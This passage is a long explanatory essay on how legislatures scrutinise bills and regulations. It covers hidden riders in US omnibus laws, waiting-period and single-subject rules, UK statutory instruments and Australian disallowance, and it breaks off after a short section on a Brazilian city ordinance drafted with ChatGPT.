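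The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 cut the tax deduction for gambling losses from 100 to 90 per cent, starting in 2026. Someone who wins $100,000 and loses $100,000 in a year has made nothing, but can deduct only $90,000 and owes tax on the other $10,000. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that most Republicans "didn't even know this was in the bill", according to Raw Story's *'Didn't even know'* (2025). Jason Smith, who chairs the House's tax-writing committee, called it a mistake by the Senate. Cruz's claim may be right, although it is convenient for people who voted for the bill. The Joint Committee on Taxation's staff presumably did know about the clause.

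### The phone records clause

The phone records clause followed news that the FBI had analysed the call records of at least eight Republican senators in 2023 while investigating President Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, added the clause in the final hours before the Senate voted, as Freking and Jalonick (2025) report in *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, agreed because he wanted Democratic senators to have the same protection from Trump's administration. The clause applied retroactively from 2022, so the senators already affected could sue.

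Many Republican senators said afterwards that they hadn't known about the clause, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, learned of it only after the Senate had passed the bill, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators’ Abilities to Sue*. Cowboy State Daily's *House Passes Bill That Repeals Spying Reparations Provision For Lummis, Others* (2025) reports that House Republicans could either remove the clause, which would send the bill back to the Senate and prolong the shutdown, or pass the bill and try to repeal the clause later. They passed the bill. Thune then refused to hold a vote on the House's repeal, and Lindsey Graham, who had said he would use the clause to sue, blocked several attempts to repeal it in the Senate.

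In January 2026 the House used the Senate's own method to get the provision repealed. Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, offered the repeal on the floor shortly before a procedural vote on a $1.2 trillion spending package. The repeal had not been in the text that left her committee, and it took many people by surprise, according to Fox News' *House jams Senate by attaching repeal of Jack Smith provision*. Funding was due to run out on 30 January, so senators risked another shutdown if they objected. They took the Homeland Security bill out of the package but left the repeal in. Trump signed the package on 3 February, according to the Office of Representative John Rose's *'Corruption, not Accountability'* (2026).

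Marsha Blackburn, one of the eight senators, has since sued former special counsel Jack Smith, who led the investigation, over her phone records, according to Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026).

### Riders that members know about

Members of Congress knew about the clause on banks in the December 2014 spending law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 would have made banks move some of their trading in swaps, contracts whose payments depend on things like interest rates or commodity prices, into separate companies without federally insured deposits. The clause removed most of that requirement. The House had passed nearly the same text as a separate bill in 2013, and The New York Times had reported that Citigroup's recommendations shaped most of that bill's 85 lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, campaigned against the clause before the vote, but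 both chambers passed the spending bill because too few of her colleagues would risk a shutdown over it.

Riders like this are common. The best-studied are limitation riders, which forbid an agency to spend money on a particular action during the fiscal year. House and Senate rules allow these but prohibit provisions in spending bills that change the law itself, though majorities routinely ignore the prohibition. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, searched the spending laws of 1989 to 2009 for "no" and "none", because limitation riders nearly always begin with one of those words. He found 105 that blocked regulations, which lasted 4.9 years on average, though half lasted two years or less. A rider that returns every year won't surprise the people who follow its subject. One, on who could get care from the Indian Health Service, was in force from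 1988 until at least 2009.

These riders can change policy even when they don't become law. In 2001 the House voted to stop the Transportation Department from processing applications by Mexican trucking companies. President Bush threatened a veto, and the two sides settled on safety standards and $140 million for inspection stations, so negotiators dropped the rider. In a longer dispute, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1999 to charge pesticide makers more for its checks that residues on food were safe. Congress used its spending laws for fiscal 2000 to 2004 to block the increase, then passed a law setting the fees itself.

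MacDonald sees limitation riders as a way for Congress to control agencies when it disagrees with the president. If he is right, Congress should drop them once the same party holds both branches, and his results support this. For riders created under divided government, the chance of disappearing in a given year rose by 40 to 72 per cent after one party took full control, depending on the model he used. His evidence that riders last longer while divided government continues is weaker. The effect appeared only when he controlled for other factors, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

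Congress has few other tools as practical as this. Copeland notes that Congress created a special procedure for overturning regulations in 1996, but by 2008 had used it to overturn only one of the nearly 48,000 that agencies had submitted.

In an earlier article, *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, MacDonald (2010) argued that riders produce policies that a majority of legislators prefer. The House vote on Mexican trucks fits this argument well, because members voted on the rider itself. But his data don't show how many members knew about each of the other riders, and some of those may mainly reflect what a subcommittee chairman wanted.

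Ryan and Minkoff studied policymaking in spending laws more broadly by measuring the length of laws from 1947 to 2020. Spending laws grew longer when the House, the Senate and the president were further apart politically, but other laws did not. Length is a rough measure of policymaking, since the extra words may only be more detailed instructions about money. Still, the result suggests that legislators use spending bills for policies they can't pass separately.

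Much of the bargaining over riders is open. In September 2023 the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross and Clean Budget Coalition published *Contentious Policy Riders in FY24 Appropriations Bills*, a list of the riders they opposed. WhoWhatWhy reports that the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees boasted of having removed 160 or 170 riders in 2017. A member who votes for a package that still contains one of these riders can at least decide whether the rest of the package justifies accepting it. If Bailey had missed the paragraph on tax returns, senators would have accepted it without making that decision.

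### Who finds a hidden clause

| Clause | Who noticed it | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings, 1999 | A lobbyist, after a tip | While the bill was pending | Law for about 11 months |
| Tax returns, 2004 | Two senators' tax staff | On the day of the vote | Removed before it took effect |
| Gambling losses, 2025 | Gamblers and reporters | After the vote | Some who had voted for it sought repeal |
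| Phone records, 2025 | House Republicans | Between the two chambers' votes | Law for about 12 weeks |

Someone noticed three of these clauses before Congress had finished with the bill, but Congress removed only one in time. It removed the tax-return clause partly because almost nobody would defend it in public and partly because Congress could pass a short stopgap while the House took it out. In November 2025, the government had already been shut for six weeks, and the Senate's leaders wanted to keep their clause. Finding a clause therefore helps only if enough members are willing to hold up the bill.

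The people who found clauses early knew the subject or had a reason to object, and usually both. Bailey recognised the problem at once because he had worked on tax for two decades. Reporters mattered more after a clause was found. Articles in the music magazine Billboard, for example, helped spread news of the copyright change.

Staff also find clauses that the public never hears about. Grassley said his committee often had to go through spending bills and remove badly drafted tax provisions. A week before the tax-return dispute, it had defeated one that would have cut off money for agencies that help the IRS trace Americans' foreign investments. His account suggests that the famous cases are only some of the clauses people try to add, though he had an interest in defending his committee's jurisdiction.

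Nobody can estimate from these cases how many clauses went unnoticed, because the known ones were unusually easy to find or had unusually determined opponents. The tax-return paragraph was in plain English and mentioned "any tax returns". If its drafter had instead added a few words to a list in existing law, as happened with sound recordings, a reader would have needed that law to understand the change. Musicians, professional gamblers and the House of Representatives could all draw attention to clauses they opposed, but nobody has much reason to look for a clause that costs millions of people a few dollars each.

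People have to read a law once it applies to them, so they will probably find a clause that takes away something valuable. They are less likely to find one that exempts a single company or stops an agency from writing a rule they didn't know it was planning.

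## Rules that give legislators time to read

Many legislatures have rules meant to ensure that a bill is public for several days beforehand, because a surprise clause is harder to find in a bill that arrives on the morning of the vote. Some also limit each bill to one subject, so there is less to search, or let a member demand that a clerk read the whole text aloud. Nearly all these rules have exceptions, which leaders who want a quick vote can often use.

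### The House's 72-hour rule

The US House can't take up a bill from a committee until a draft of the committee's report has been public for 72 hours. The same wait applies to bills that skipped committee and to compromises with the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025). Until 2019 the rule counted days rather than hours, so leaders could meet its three-day requirement by releasing a bill on Monday evening and bringing it up on Wednesday morning.

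The House loosened the rule in 2021. The waiting period can now start before a member formally introduces the bill, and it doesn't restart if the House later changes the text with a self-executing rule. Leaders can therefore publish a bill, wait three days and replace part of it just before the vote. For 2025 and 2026, the Republican leadership promised to wait until the third calendar day after publishing any major change of this kind, except "in the most exigent of circumstances". In May 2025 it brought up the One Big Beautiful Bill Act within hours of publishing the last changes.

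A simple majority can also waive the 72-hour wait by adopting a special rule. One from December 2024 includes the sentence "All points of order against consideration of the bill are waived" (Congressional Record, 2024). A point of order is a member's objection that the House is breaking its own rules, so once the House adopts the special rule, no member can insist on the wait.

The House normally has to wait one legislative day before taking up the special rule itself, but a legislative day ends whenever the House adjourns. On 23 June 2016 the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 and took up the rule three minutes later.

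The House can suspend these rules if two-thirds of members agree. In 2021 and 2022 it handled 783 of 1,106 measures this way, or 71 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most were presumably uncontroversial, and many had probably been public for weeks, so the figure doesn't show how often members had less than 72 hours to read them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* notes that in the next Congress the House also used suspension for large spending packages and stopgap funding bills.

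Even members who get the full 72 hours to read a bill usually can't amend it on the floor. Bloomberg Government found that in 2025 the Rules Committee barred all floor amendments to about 84 per cent of the measures it sent to the floor. A member who discovers a bad clause can still warn colleagues, press the leadership to remove it or vote against the whole bill.

### Waiting periods in state constitutions

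New York and California put their waiting periods in their constitutions, so legislators can't waive them with an ordinary majority vote.

| Legislature | Wait | What it takes to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| US House | 72 hours | A simple majority, through a special rule |
| New York | Three days | A message from the governor |
| California | 72 hours | An emergency declared by the governor and two-thirds of the chamber |

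In New York, the governor can send a "message of necessity" explaining why the legislature needs to vote at once. In *Maybee v. State of New York* (2005), the state's highest court declined to judge whether a governor's reasons were good enough. Using a message takes very little time. In the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), a transcript from May, Senator Michael Gianaris asks whether there is a message "at the desk" for a spending bill, and the presiding officer says there is.

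The number of bills that passed either chamber this way fell from 144 in 1996 to three in 2013, then rose to 29 in 2026, according to *Tale of the Tape* (2026) by the advocacy group NYPIRG. Fifteen of the 29 provided short-term emergency funding because the budget was 58 days late, and nine more made up the main state budget. The 29 bills are few compared with the 759 that passed both chambers by early June, but they include the ones that spend most of the money.

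One proposed amendment, summarised by BillTrack50, would forbid messages of necessity for budget and appropriation bills. Legislators would then have three days to read the final budget, but they would also have to publish every emergency funding bill three days before voting on it.

California voters approved Proposition 54 in 2016. No bill may pass unless it has been on the internet "in its final form" for at least 72 hours, according to the text in IVN's *CA Bail Reform Bill Stretches The 72-Hour Notice Law* (2018). There is an exception for emergencies such as natural disasters, according to the California Secretary of State.

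Legislators soon limited the rule's effect by applying it only to the last vote before a bill goes to the governor. The R Street Institute complained that in 2017 the Assembly voted on nearly 90 bills apparently without waiting. CapRadio (2017) reports that people who had expected the rule to cover the first chamber too were disappointed.

The legislature also publishes amendments before adopting them, which starts the 72-hour reading period sooner. *How Is a Bill ‘In Print’ When It Will Be Amended Days* (Micheli, 2025) gives the example of a text published on 27 August 2022 but marked as amended on 29 August. The mismatch in dates does little harm, since anyone could read the new wording for the full 72 hours.

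Budget "trailer bills" are a more serious way around public scrutiny. They are supposed to carry out the budget, but LAist reports that leaders also use them to make late policy changes without months of public hearings. A CalMatters (2026) commentary accuses Governor Gavin Newsom of demanding trailer bills that had "little or nothing to do with" the state's finances. Even a full 72 hours allows much less scrutiny than those hearings would.

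### What waiting changes

After California's first session under the rule, two senators gave differing accounts of its effects in Fox and Hounds Daily's *What a difference three days makes*. Jim Beall said the rule had helped him pass a package of housing bills because the sponsors had to explain it earlier and his colleagues could be confident that nobody had added anything at the last minute. Kevin de León, who led the Senate, blamed the rule for the failure of his clean electricity bill, which unions and utilities opposed, and said that 72 hours in the last week of a session "is like three months". The legislature passed his bill the following year, so the rule may have delayed it, but other things could have changed in the meantime.

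Leaders still finish some bills about as late as the rule allows. In *Chart of 72-Hour Bills in the California Legislature*, Micheli (2024) counted 110 bills from 2018 to 2024 that were subject to the wait on the session's last day, between 10 and 25 a year. In September 2025, the governor and legislative leaders settled a climate deal early on a Wednesday, and legislators voted on it that Saturday, according to CalMatters (2025). At a hearing that Wednesday night, senators from both parties complained that leaders had unveiled spending bills the day before, leaving no time to amend them. Democrats still approved the session's late measures overwhelmingly.

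The California rule seems to settle the text of major bills a few days before the final vote. The evidence that it changes results comes mostly from participants, such as Beall and de León, who each spoke just after the rule had helped or hurt one of their own bills. Comparing bills with long and short waits wouldn't reliably show whether the rule changes results, or how much a longer wait changes votes or news coverage, because leaders tend to hurry the bills they expect trouble with.

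A waiting period should help readers catch some drafting errors. Lewallen describes a 2013 bill that would have funded the federal government with $967 million instead of $967 billion, which an attentive reader could notice in seconds. An omission like the one in the 2017 tax law takes an expert to notice, but a few more days would have given experts a chance to point it out before the vote. Lewallen's study doesn't measure how long members had to read each text, but it does find that the Senate had to correct more documents when it cut its drafting office's budget. Paying for more drafters may therefore prevent errors that a waiting period would only help readers find.

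A final-form rule can also make errors harder to correct. Any change restarts the waiting period, so a legislature that finds a mistake on the last day of its session may have to pass the bill with the mistake or lose the bill. A lobbyist waiting outside the California Senate in 2017 described the same effect on his work: "You can't ask them to change the bill. They won't do it."

KPBS reports that opponents of Proposition 54 predicted its three-day review period would help lobbyists organise campaigns against bills they disliked. The California Chamber of Commerce supported the rule partly because it would give legislators time to hear from constituents, according to California Globe. Charles Munger Jr., who spent nearly $11 million promoting the proposition, argued that a bill that can't survive three days of public review is probably a bad one.

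Opponents of the waiting period were right that organised groups gain the most from it, because they can pay someone to read a bill in three days. But lobbyists who took part in the negotiations already know what is in the bill. The best argument for the rule is that it gives the lobbyists' opponents, reporters and legislators' own staff time to find out too, and any of them can then tell a member who hasn't read it.

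### Reading bills aloud

Many legislatures must read each bill three times, often on three different days. The practice dates from a time when printed copies were scarce. Clerks now usually read only the title, and legislators can often waive the requirement for separate days. The Texas constitution, for example, lets four-fifths of a chamber waive it.

In 2019, Republicans in the Colorado Senate used the state's reading requirement to demand a full reading of a bill of about 2,000 pages. The Democratic majority had several computers read different parts at once, at roughly 650 words a minute. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled in *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021) that this did not count as reading the bill.

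In the US Senate, one senator can usually force the clerks to read a bill aloud by refusing to let the chamber skip the reading. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, did this in March 2021 with the 628-page coronavirus relief bill. The clerks took almost 11 hours and finished at about 2 a.m. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, then asked to cut the debate from 20 hours to three. No Republican was there to object, so the reading led to a shorter debate.

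Chuck Schumer forced a reading of the Senate's 940-page version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in June 2025. The reading took nearly 16 hours, at about 59 pages an hour, the same pace as in 2021. The delay gave reporters and staff most of a day with the text, which was probably more useful than the reading itself. The version the clerks read contained a clause on state AI laws that the Senate removed two days later.

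### One subject to a bill

A waiting period helps less if the bill is too long to search in that time. Forty-three state constitutions have some rule limiting a law to one subject (Briffault, 2019, *The Single-Subject Rule*). New Jersey adopted the first general version in 1844, when many voters were angry about hasty bills that mixed unrelated measures.

A rule that limits each bill to one subject is hard to apply because it is hard to decide what counts as a subject. A Pennsylvania court observed in 1895 that any two subjects can be combined under a sufficiently general heading. Most courts give legislators the benefit of the doubt. By 2005, Minnesota's courts had found only five violations in 148 years.

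On the last night of its 2024 session, the Minnesota Senate took up a bill of more than 1,400 pages at about 11:36 p.m. and passed it at about 11:42, according to the Ramsey County District Court (2025). The bill's title began "An act relating to the operation and financing of state government", but the bill also banned binary triggers, which make a gun fire once when the user pulls the trigger and again on release. A gun owners' group sued, and the state conceded that the ban had nothing to do with the subject in the title.

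In May 2026 the state's court of appeals upheld the trial judge's decision to strike out the ban and leave the rest of the law in place. Larkin (2026), who wrote the opinion in *Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus vs. Tim Walz, et al*, shares the judge's concern that the legislature had abandoned "all bounds of reason and restraint", but says precedent favours removing only the offending clause. In another case the same day, the court accepted that the law complied in general, because many of its provisions concerned the running of state government.

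The state had also argued that transparency was no longer a major concern, because legislators and the public could use online tools to find what was in a bill. Searching helps people who already know what to look for, but it is less useful for finding provisions they don't expect.

If a court removes only the unrelated provision, legislators have little reason to stop attaching such provisions, because they risk losing only that provision, and only if somebody sues. The trial judge predicted "hundreds of lawsuits" challenging the 2024 omnibus law piece by piece, according to a petition published by the Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus (2026). *2024 omnibus bill faces new lawsuit claiming it violates single-subject rule* (Brown, 2026) reports that business groups challenged the law's rules on paid leave and other employment matters in March 2026.

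A challenge can also come too late. In Iowa, the state can cure the defect by adding the law to its official code. In August 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court held that an alleged violation in a budget bill did not invalidate later enacted versions of the same statutes (Shanahan, 2026).

Stricter courts have had mixed results. Oklahoma's supreme court found at least 11 violations between 1991 and 2016 and complained of "growing weary of admonishing the Legislature", which kept passing such laws. In 2023 North Dakota's supreme court struck down an omnibus bill, mostly on state operations and spending, and legislators returned for a special session and passed its contents as more than a dozen separate bills (CSG Midwest, 2024). Striking down the whole law seems to have changed their behaviour, at least that time, but doing so also puts at risk provisions that nobody objects to.

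Splitting up bills can also break useful bargains. Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, argues that trading votes isn't necessarily harmful and that the public can follow a compromise more easily when all of it is in one law. He thinks courts should worry about riders instead. Briffault agrees that riders are harder to defend but doubts that judges can tell them from trades, because a bill's sponsors may not know whether it has enough votes without the extra clause. He concludes that usually deferring and striking down only the worst cases is "probably the least bad approach" for courts.

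### A duty to read

The campaign group DownsizeDC drafted a Read the Bills Act that would require anyone voting for a bill to swear that they had read all of it or heard it read. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has proposed a waiting period of one day for every 20 pages. At that rate, the House would have had to wait 52 days to vote on the bill it passed in May 2025.

An oath would be hard to check, and members could truthfully swear they had read the 24-word food-aid cut without knowing what it did. Requiring the oath only for a yes vote would also make it easier to oppose a bill than to support it. If a spending bill were due at midnight, members who hadn't finished reading it would have to let the government shut down.

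The moral argument for reading is stronger. People have to obey a law whether or not they have read it, so it seems wrong for legislators to impose it on them without having read it. Contract law generally holds people to what they sign even if they didn't read the small print, but they are mostly risking their own money, while a legislator's vote binds other people.

John Stuart Mill came close to the opposite view in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought a large assembly was unfit to write laws because each clause has to fit all the others. He wanted a small expert commission to draft bills, which Parliament could pass, reject or send back, but not rewrite. Members would be responsible for deciding whether the country should have the law, which doesn't obviously require them to study every clause.

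But they can't decide that without knowing what the bill does. In 2009 John Conyers, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked what good it was to read a thousand-page bill without two days and two lawyers to work out what it meant. He was right that reading isn't enough, but his complaint is also an argument for giving members more time and legal help.

A more reasonable duty is to make sure that people who understand each part of a bill have read it, know what the member would object to, and have time to warn her before she votes. A member could read every word herself and still fail in this duty. Kent Conrad met much of it in 2004 by dividing the omnibus among his aides.

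## Regulations approved by Westminster parliaments with little scrutiny

The British Parliament also approves a lot of law that most of its members have not read, but length is seldom the reason. Much of this law consists of statutory instruments, which ministers make under powers that an Act gives them, and many are only a few pages long. The government laid 1,957 statutory instruments before Parliament between late January 2020 and early March 2022, or about 930 a year, according to the *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* (2022) from the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament.

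### How an instrument becomes law

The parent Act, which gives a minister the power to make an instrument, sets the limits of that power and usually sets out how Parliament will check the instrument. Lawyers in the minister's department normally draft the instrument, while specialist counsel draft bills. The department also writes an explanatory memorandum in plain English. An MP who reads only the memorandum is relying on the people who want the instrument to pass.

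There are three main procedures. The last column shows how often ministers used each one for the 582 instruments they laid in response to Covid-19.

| Procedure | Does the minister sign it first? | What Parliament does | Covid-19 instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | Yes | Nothing, unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days | 417 |
| Made affirmative | Yes | Approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days, or it lapses | 118 |
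| Draft affirmative | No | Approves it before the minister can sign | 44 |

Under all three, members must accept or reject the whole instrument. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* (2021) mentions only two Acts that let Parliament amend instruments, one on the census and one on civil emergencies.

In the Commons, a small committee usually debates an affirmative instrument. The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) calls these committees "pointless", because they vote only on a "toothless" motion to take note of the instrument. The whole House can then approve it without further debate. Parallel Parliament's *Business without Debate* (2026) records that MPs agreed to several instruments in a row this way on 18 March 2026. One defined "family" for the purposes of the new Armed Forces Commissioner,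 and another concerned grants to a trust that looks after churches.

### Why Parliament almost never refuses

Between 1968 and November 2021, the Lords defeated the government over just five statutory instruments, according to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021). Peers voted four times to reject an instrument and twice to postpone a decision. The Commons has also very rarely rejected instruments, though MPs annulled an order on paraffin prices in October 1979.

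Peers hesitate to block regulations partly because they are unelected. In October 2015 they delayed regulations on tax credits until the government met certain conditions. The next day ministers announced a review of the Lords' powers under Lord Strathclyde, who recommended letting the Commons overrule the Lords on statutory instruments. Three Lords committees replied that the review should have examined the balance of power between Parliament and the government instead. Ministers did not change the law, but warned that they would "remain prepared to act" if peers voted down instruments that MPs had approved.

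Rejecting an instrument often has limited consequences, because the government can lay a new version straight away. In 1968 the Lords approved an order on Southern Rhodesia only weeks after rejecting an almost identical one. MPs who vote down a typical instrument risk a few weeks' delay, not the government shutdown that may follow when Congress votes down an omnibus spending bill. Rejecting an emergency health regulation, however, could do real harm.

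MPs have little reason to try to block regulations. Those in the governing party don't usually want to defeat their own minister, and the others seldom have the votes. To stop a negative instrument, an MP has to table a motion to annul it, called a prayer, and the government largely controls whether the House has time to debate it. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) describes two contentious instruments that the Commons never debated, one on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland and the other on the Scottish Parliament's gender recognition bill. *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) points out that the government improved its record on allowing such debates by finding time for them on three successive days in April 2021, just before the session ended.

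An MP who spends an evening reading a statutory instrument and finds a bad clause can't propose an amendment and has almost no chance of defeating the whole instrument. The Hansard Society's *Written evidence to the House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee* calls these two facts "powerful disincentives to scrutiny". The MP could sensibly spend the evening on something else. A US omnibus bill can surprise members who would have objected if they had had time to read it, whereas British members often have time to read an instrument but can do very little with what they learn.

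Peers who dislike an instrument but won't reject it can pass a motion of regret, which has no legal effect. In 2021 they passed one by 221 votes to 211 over regulations that required people working in care homes to be vaccinated against Covid-19.

### Bills that leave the policy for later

The weak checks on instruments matter more when the parent Act began as a skeleton bill, which leaves nearly all the important decisions to later regulations. The Haulage Permits and Trailer Registration Bill, which Parliament considered in 2018, had 24 clauses. Sixteen of them gave ministers powers to make law, and the first five all began "Regulations may". An MP could read the whole bill and still not know what hauliers would have to do.

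Henry VIII powers, named after a king associated with rule by proclamation, let a minister amend or repeal an Act by regulation. Both Houses may have spent months debating the Act line by line, but each debates the regulation only once or not at all.

Two House of Lords committees criticised these practices in reports published together on 24 November 2021. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines the powers that bills would give to ministers. In *Democracy Denied?*, it accepted that Henry VIII powers are sometimes justified but objected to ministers taking them "just in case". It wanted departments to declare when a bill was a skeleton and explain why no other approach would work. It also complained about "disguised" legislation, meaning guidance, protocols and similar documents that have legal effect but often never go before Parliament.

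The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the instruments themselves. In *Government by Diktat*, it argued that regulations made under skeleton Acts should go through a tougher procedure that lets Parliament propose changes to a draft. Otherwise members would have no chance to change the policy, because it wasn't in the bill and they couldn't amend the regulations.

This second argument is very strong, but the committees' claim that the problem is growing is harder to test. In its first five years or so, the committee on delegated powers criticised only four bills as skeletons, and by 2018 it said it was "becoming very familiar" with them. But these are the committee's own judgements, and it had said earlier that the extent of the problem was "not directly quantifiable". The complaint is also old. Critics said much the same to a government inquiry that reported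 in 1932, and in the early 1990s witnesses complained about a Child Support Act that contained more than 100 powers to make regulations.

The Childcare Bill of 2015 shows that a skeleton bill doesn't always save the government time. Elizabeth Gardiner, who then led the government's bill drafters, recalled that it "ground to a halt for months while the policy caught up with the legislation".

### Brexit and Covid-19

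When Britain left the European Union, ministers needed to rewrite a large body of law quickly. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 let them choose the procedure for many of the instruments, so Parliament had a committee in each House read those that ministers proposed to make under the negative procedure. The committees could recommend the affirmative procedure instead. Ministers didn't have to agree, but by November 2021 they had accepted every recommendation.

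The Act also had an urgent procedure that let an instrument become law for 28 days before Parliament examined it. The Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement* explains that when Boris Johnson's government suspended Parliament in 2019, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued in the Supreme Court that ministers would have to use this procedure more often.

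During the pandemic, it became normal for ministers to sign instruments before laying them in Parliament, as they did with 535 of the 582 Covid-19 instruments, or 92 per cent. Sixty-six were already in force when ministers laid them. By convention, a negative instrument should not take effect until at least 21 days after it is laid, but 228 of the 417 negative instruments took effect sooner. The Conservative MP Steve Baker complained that Parliament had become "a retrospective rubber stamp", in a speech published as *Democratic control of political power matters*.

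Sometimes the government changed the rules again soon after members had approved them. In March 2021 the Lords debated and approved regulations that banned evictions until the end of that month. Four days later the government laid new regulations that extended the ban to the end of May.

Haste also led to mistakes. In October 2021 ministers left 12 countries off a list of those whose vaccination certificates England would recognise. Someone signed a version of some insolvency rules that wasn't final. One set of self-isolation rules lapsed because officials forgot to schedule the vote needed to keep it in force.

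An MP could easily have noticed the missing countries but could not have moved an amendment to add them. The government fixed the list in three days with another instrument, whereas Congress took more than two years to correct the US tax code when it was missing one line about building improvements. The ease of making instruments therefore also helps ministers correct them.

### Who reads the instruments

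Some people in Parliament do read instruments closely. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments has members from both Houses and lawyers to advise it. *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, one of its reports, explains that the committee assesses the technical quality of each instrument. The committee checks, for example, whether the drafting is clear and whether the parent Act allows what the minister has done, but it does not consider whether the policy is good.

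The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy behind instruments and tells the Lords which ones deserve attention. Parliament's Procedure Browser lists 3,696 instruments about which the committee had no concerns, under *No comment by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) (House of Lords)*. In the Scottish Parliament, one committee, the Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee, examines both instruments and the powers in bills. It met 33 times in the year to April 2026.

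These committees can find problems that an ordinary member would probably miss. During the first lockdown, official guidance in England said people could take only one form of exercise a day. The Lords committee compared this with the regulations, which contained no such limit. It wrote to Matt Hancock, the health secretary, who confirmed that only the regulations were enforceable. Another set of pandemic regulations depended on the term "critical worker" but left its meaning to guidance, which ministers could change without asking Parliament.

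Other members can also use their work. In March 2026 a motion in the Lords regretted that regulations on how schools record the restraint of pupils came with an estimate that understated the cost. The motion cited a report from the committee, according to Westminster Brief's *Schools (Recording and Reporting of Seclusion and Restraint) (No. 2) (England) Regulations* (2026). A peer who hadn't read the regulations could use that report to question the minister.

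Ministers seem to accept the committees' advice most readily when it concerns paperwork or procedure. After the Lords committee questioned senior officials between 2016 and 2018, the government set up a unit to study the committees' reports, improved its training and put a senior official in each department in charge of instruments. The government conceded less on skeleton bills. When three committees complained about them in September 2020, Jacob Rees-Mogg, the leader of the Commons, agreed to consider writing to ministers to encourage them to take fewer powers "where possible".

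### Disallowance in Australia

Australia's federal Parliament also follows the Westminster model, but a single member there has more influence over regulations. Under the Legislation Act 2003, a member of either house can move to disallow an instrument, or just one of its provisions, within 15 sitting days after the government tables the instrument. If the house has not dealt with the motion within another 15 sitting days, the instrument or provision is automatically disallowed.

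In Britain, by contrast, an instrument stays in force if MPs never get to debate the prayer against it, so a government can avoid a debate by not scheduling one. An Australian government that does the same loses its regulation. Australian governments also often lack a majority in the Senate, so they may have to bargain with the senators who object. Australian members can't rewrite an instrument either, and some instruments are exempt from disallowance. But a member who finds one bad provision can try to remove it without losing the rest, which gives her a better reason to read the text than a British MP has.

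### The case for delegation and the plans for reform

Even the critics accept that Parliament needs to delegate. Debating all 930 instruments a year for half an hour each would take 465 hours. Most make small technical changes, and if Acts contained the same detail, Parliament would have to pass a new one whenever a fee or form changed. The government also needs to act quickly in an emergency. In July 2020, after laying 127 Covid-19 instruments, it said they had let it "swiftly put in place the legislation needed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Leader of the House* (2020).

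Officials also gave the Lords committees some less persuasive reasons for skeleton bills. Gardiner said that ministers sometimes have practical or political reasons to introduce a bill before they have worked out the policy. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee answered that such a bill "must always be premature". Rees-Mogg said that a newly elected government is in a hurry to keep its promises. That explains why ministers like skeleton bills, but not why Parliament should accept them. Gardiner and Rees-Mogg both thought that a 2015 bill on devolving power to cities had to be a skeleton, since its aims depended on ministers having wide powers. That argument is better, but it applies to few bills.

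The Hansard Society's 2023 proposals are meant to shift time from routine instruments to controversial ones. Ministers would normally lay every instrument in draft. A joint committee of MPs and peers, with expert staff, would let most through at once and send the rest to permanent Commons committees that could question ministers and officials. MPs could approve an instrument on condition that the minister changed it, and peers could ask the Commons to reconsider.

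Conditional approval is probably the most useful of these ideas, because it would give an MP who found a bad clause an alternative to rejecting the whole instrument. A government with a large majority could still outvote her, but the minister would at least have to defend the clause. The proposal to let peers ask the Commons to reconsider is much older. A royal commission recommended a version of it in 2000 and a Lords working group supported it in 2011, but neither led to a change.

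The society's *Letter to the Prime Minister* (2023) said that some of its proposals needed only new standing orders, the rules each House sets for itself, while others needed a new Act. The old system was still operating in early 2026. Ministers made instruments under the negative procedure in February, and MPs approved others without debate in March.

In June 2025 the Lords passed a bill to change the law on statutory instruments, and the Commons was due to consider it that September. Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2025) records one speaker's objection that the bill would give the Lords powers "arguably greater" than those of the elected House. In April 2026 a Lords committee proposed a much smaller change, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). In debates on delegated legislation, the clock in the chamber would time each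 speech instead of the whole debate. If the House agreed, it would try this and review the results in spring 2027.

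## What AI is already used for in writing and reading bills

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after it became law.

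The ordinance was short and dealt with one subject, so any councillor could have read it in a few minutes and decided whether it was a good idea. It is therefore poor evidence of what would happen with a 1,000-page bill, but it showed that a legislature could pass AI-written text without knowing it.

### Drafting with a chatbot

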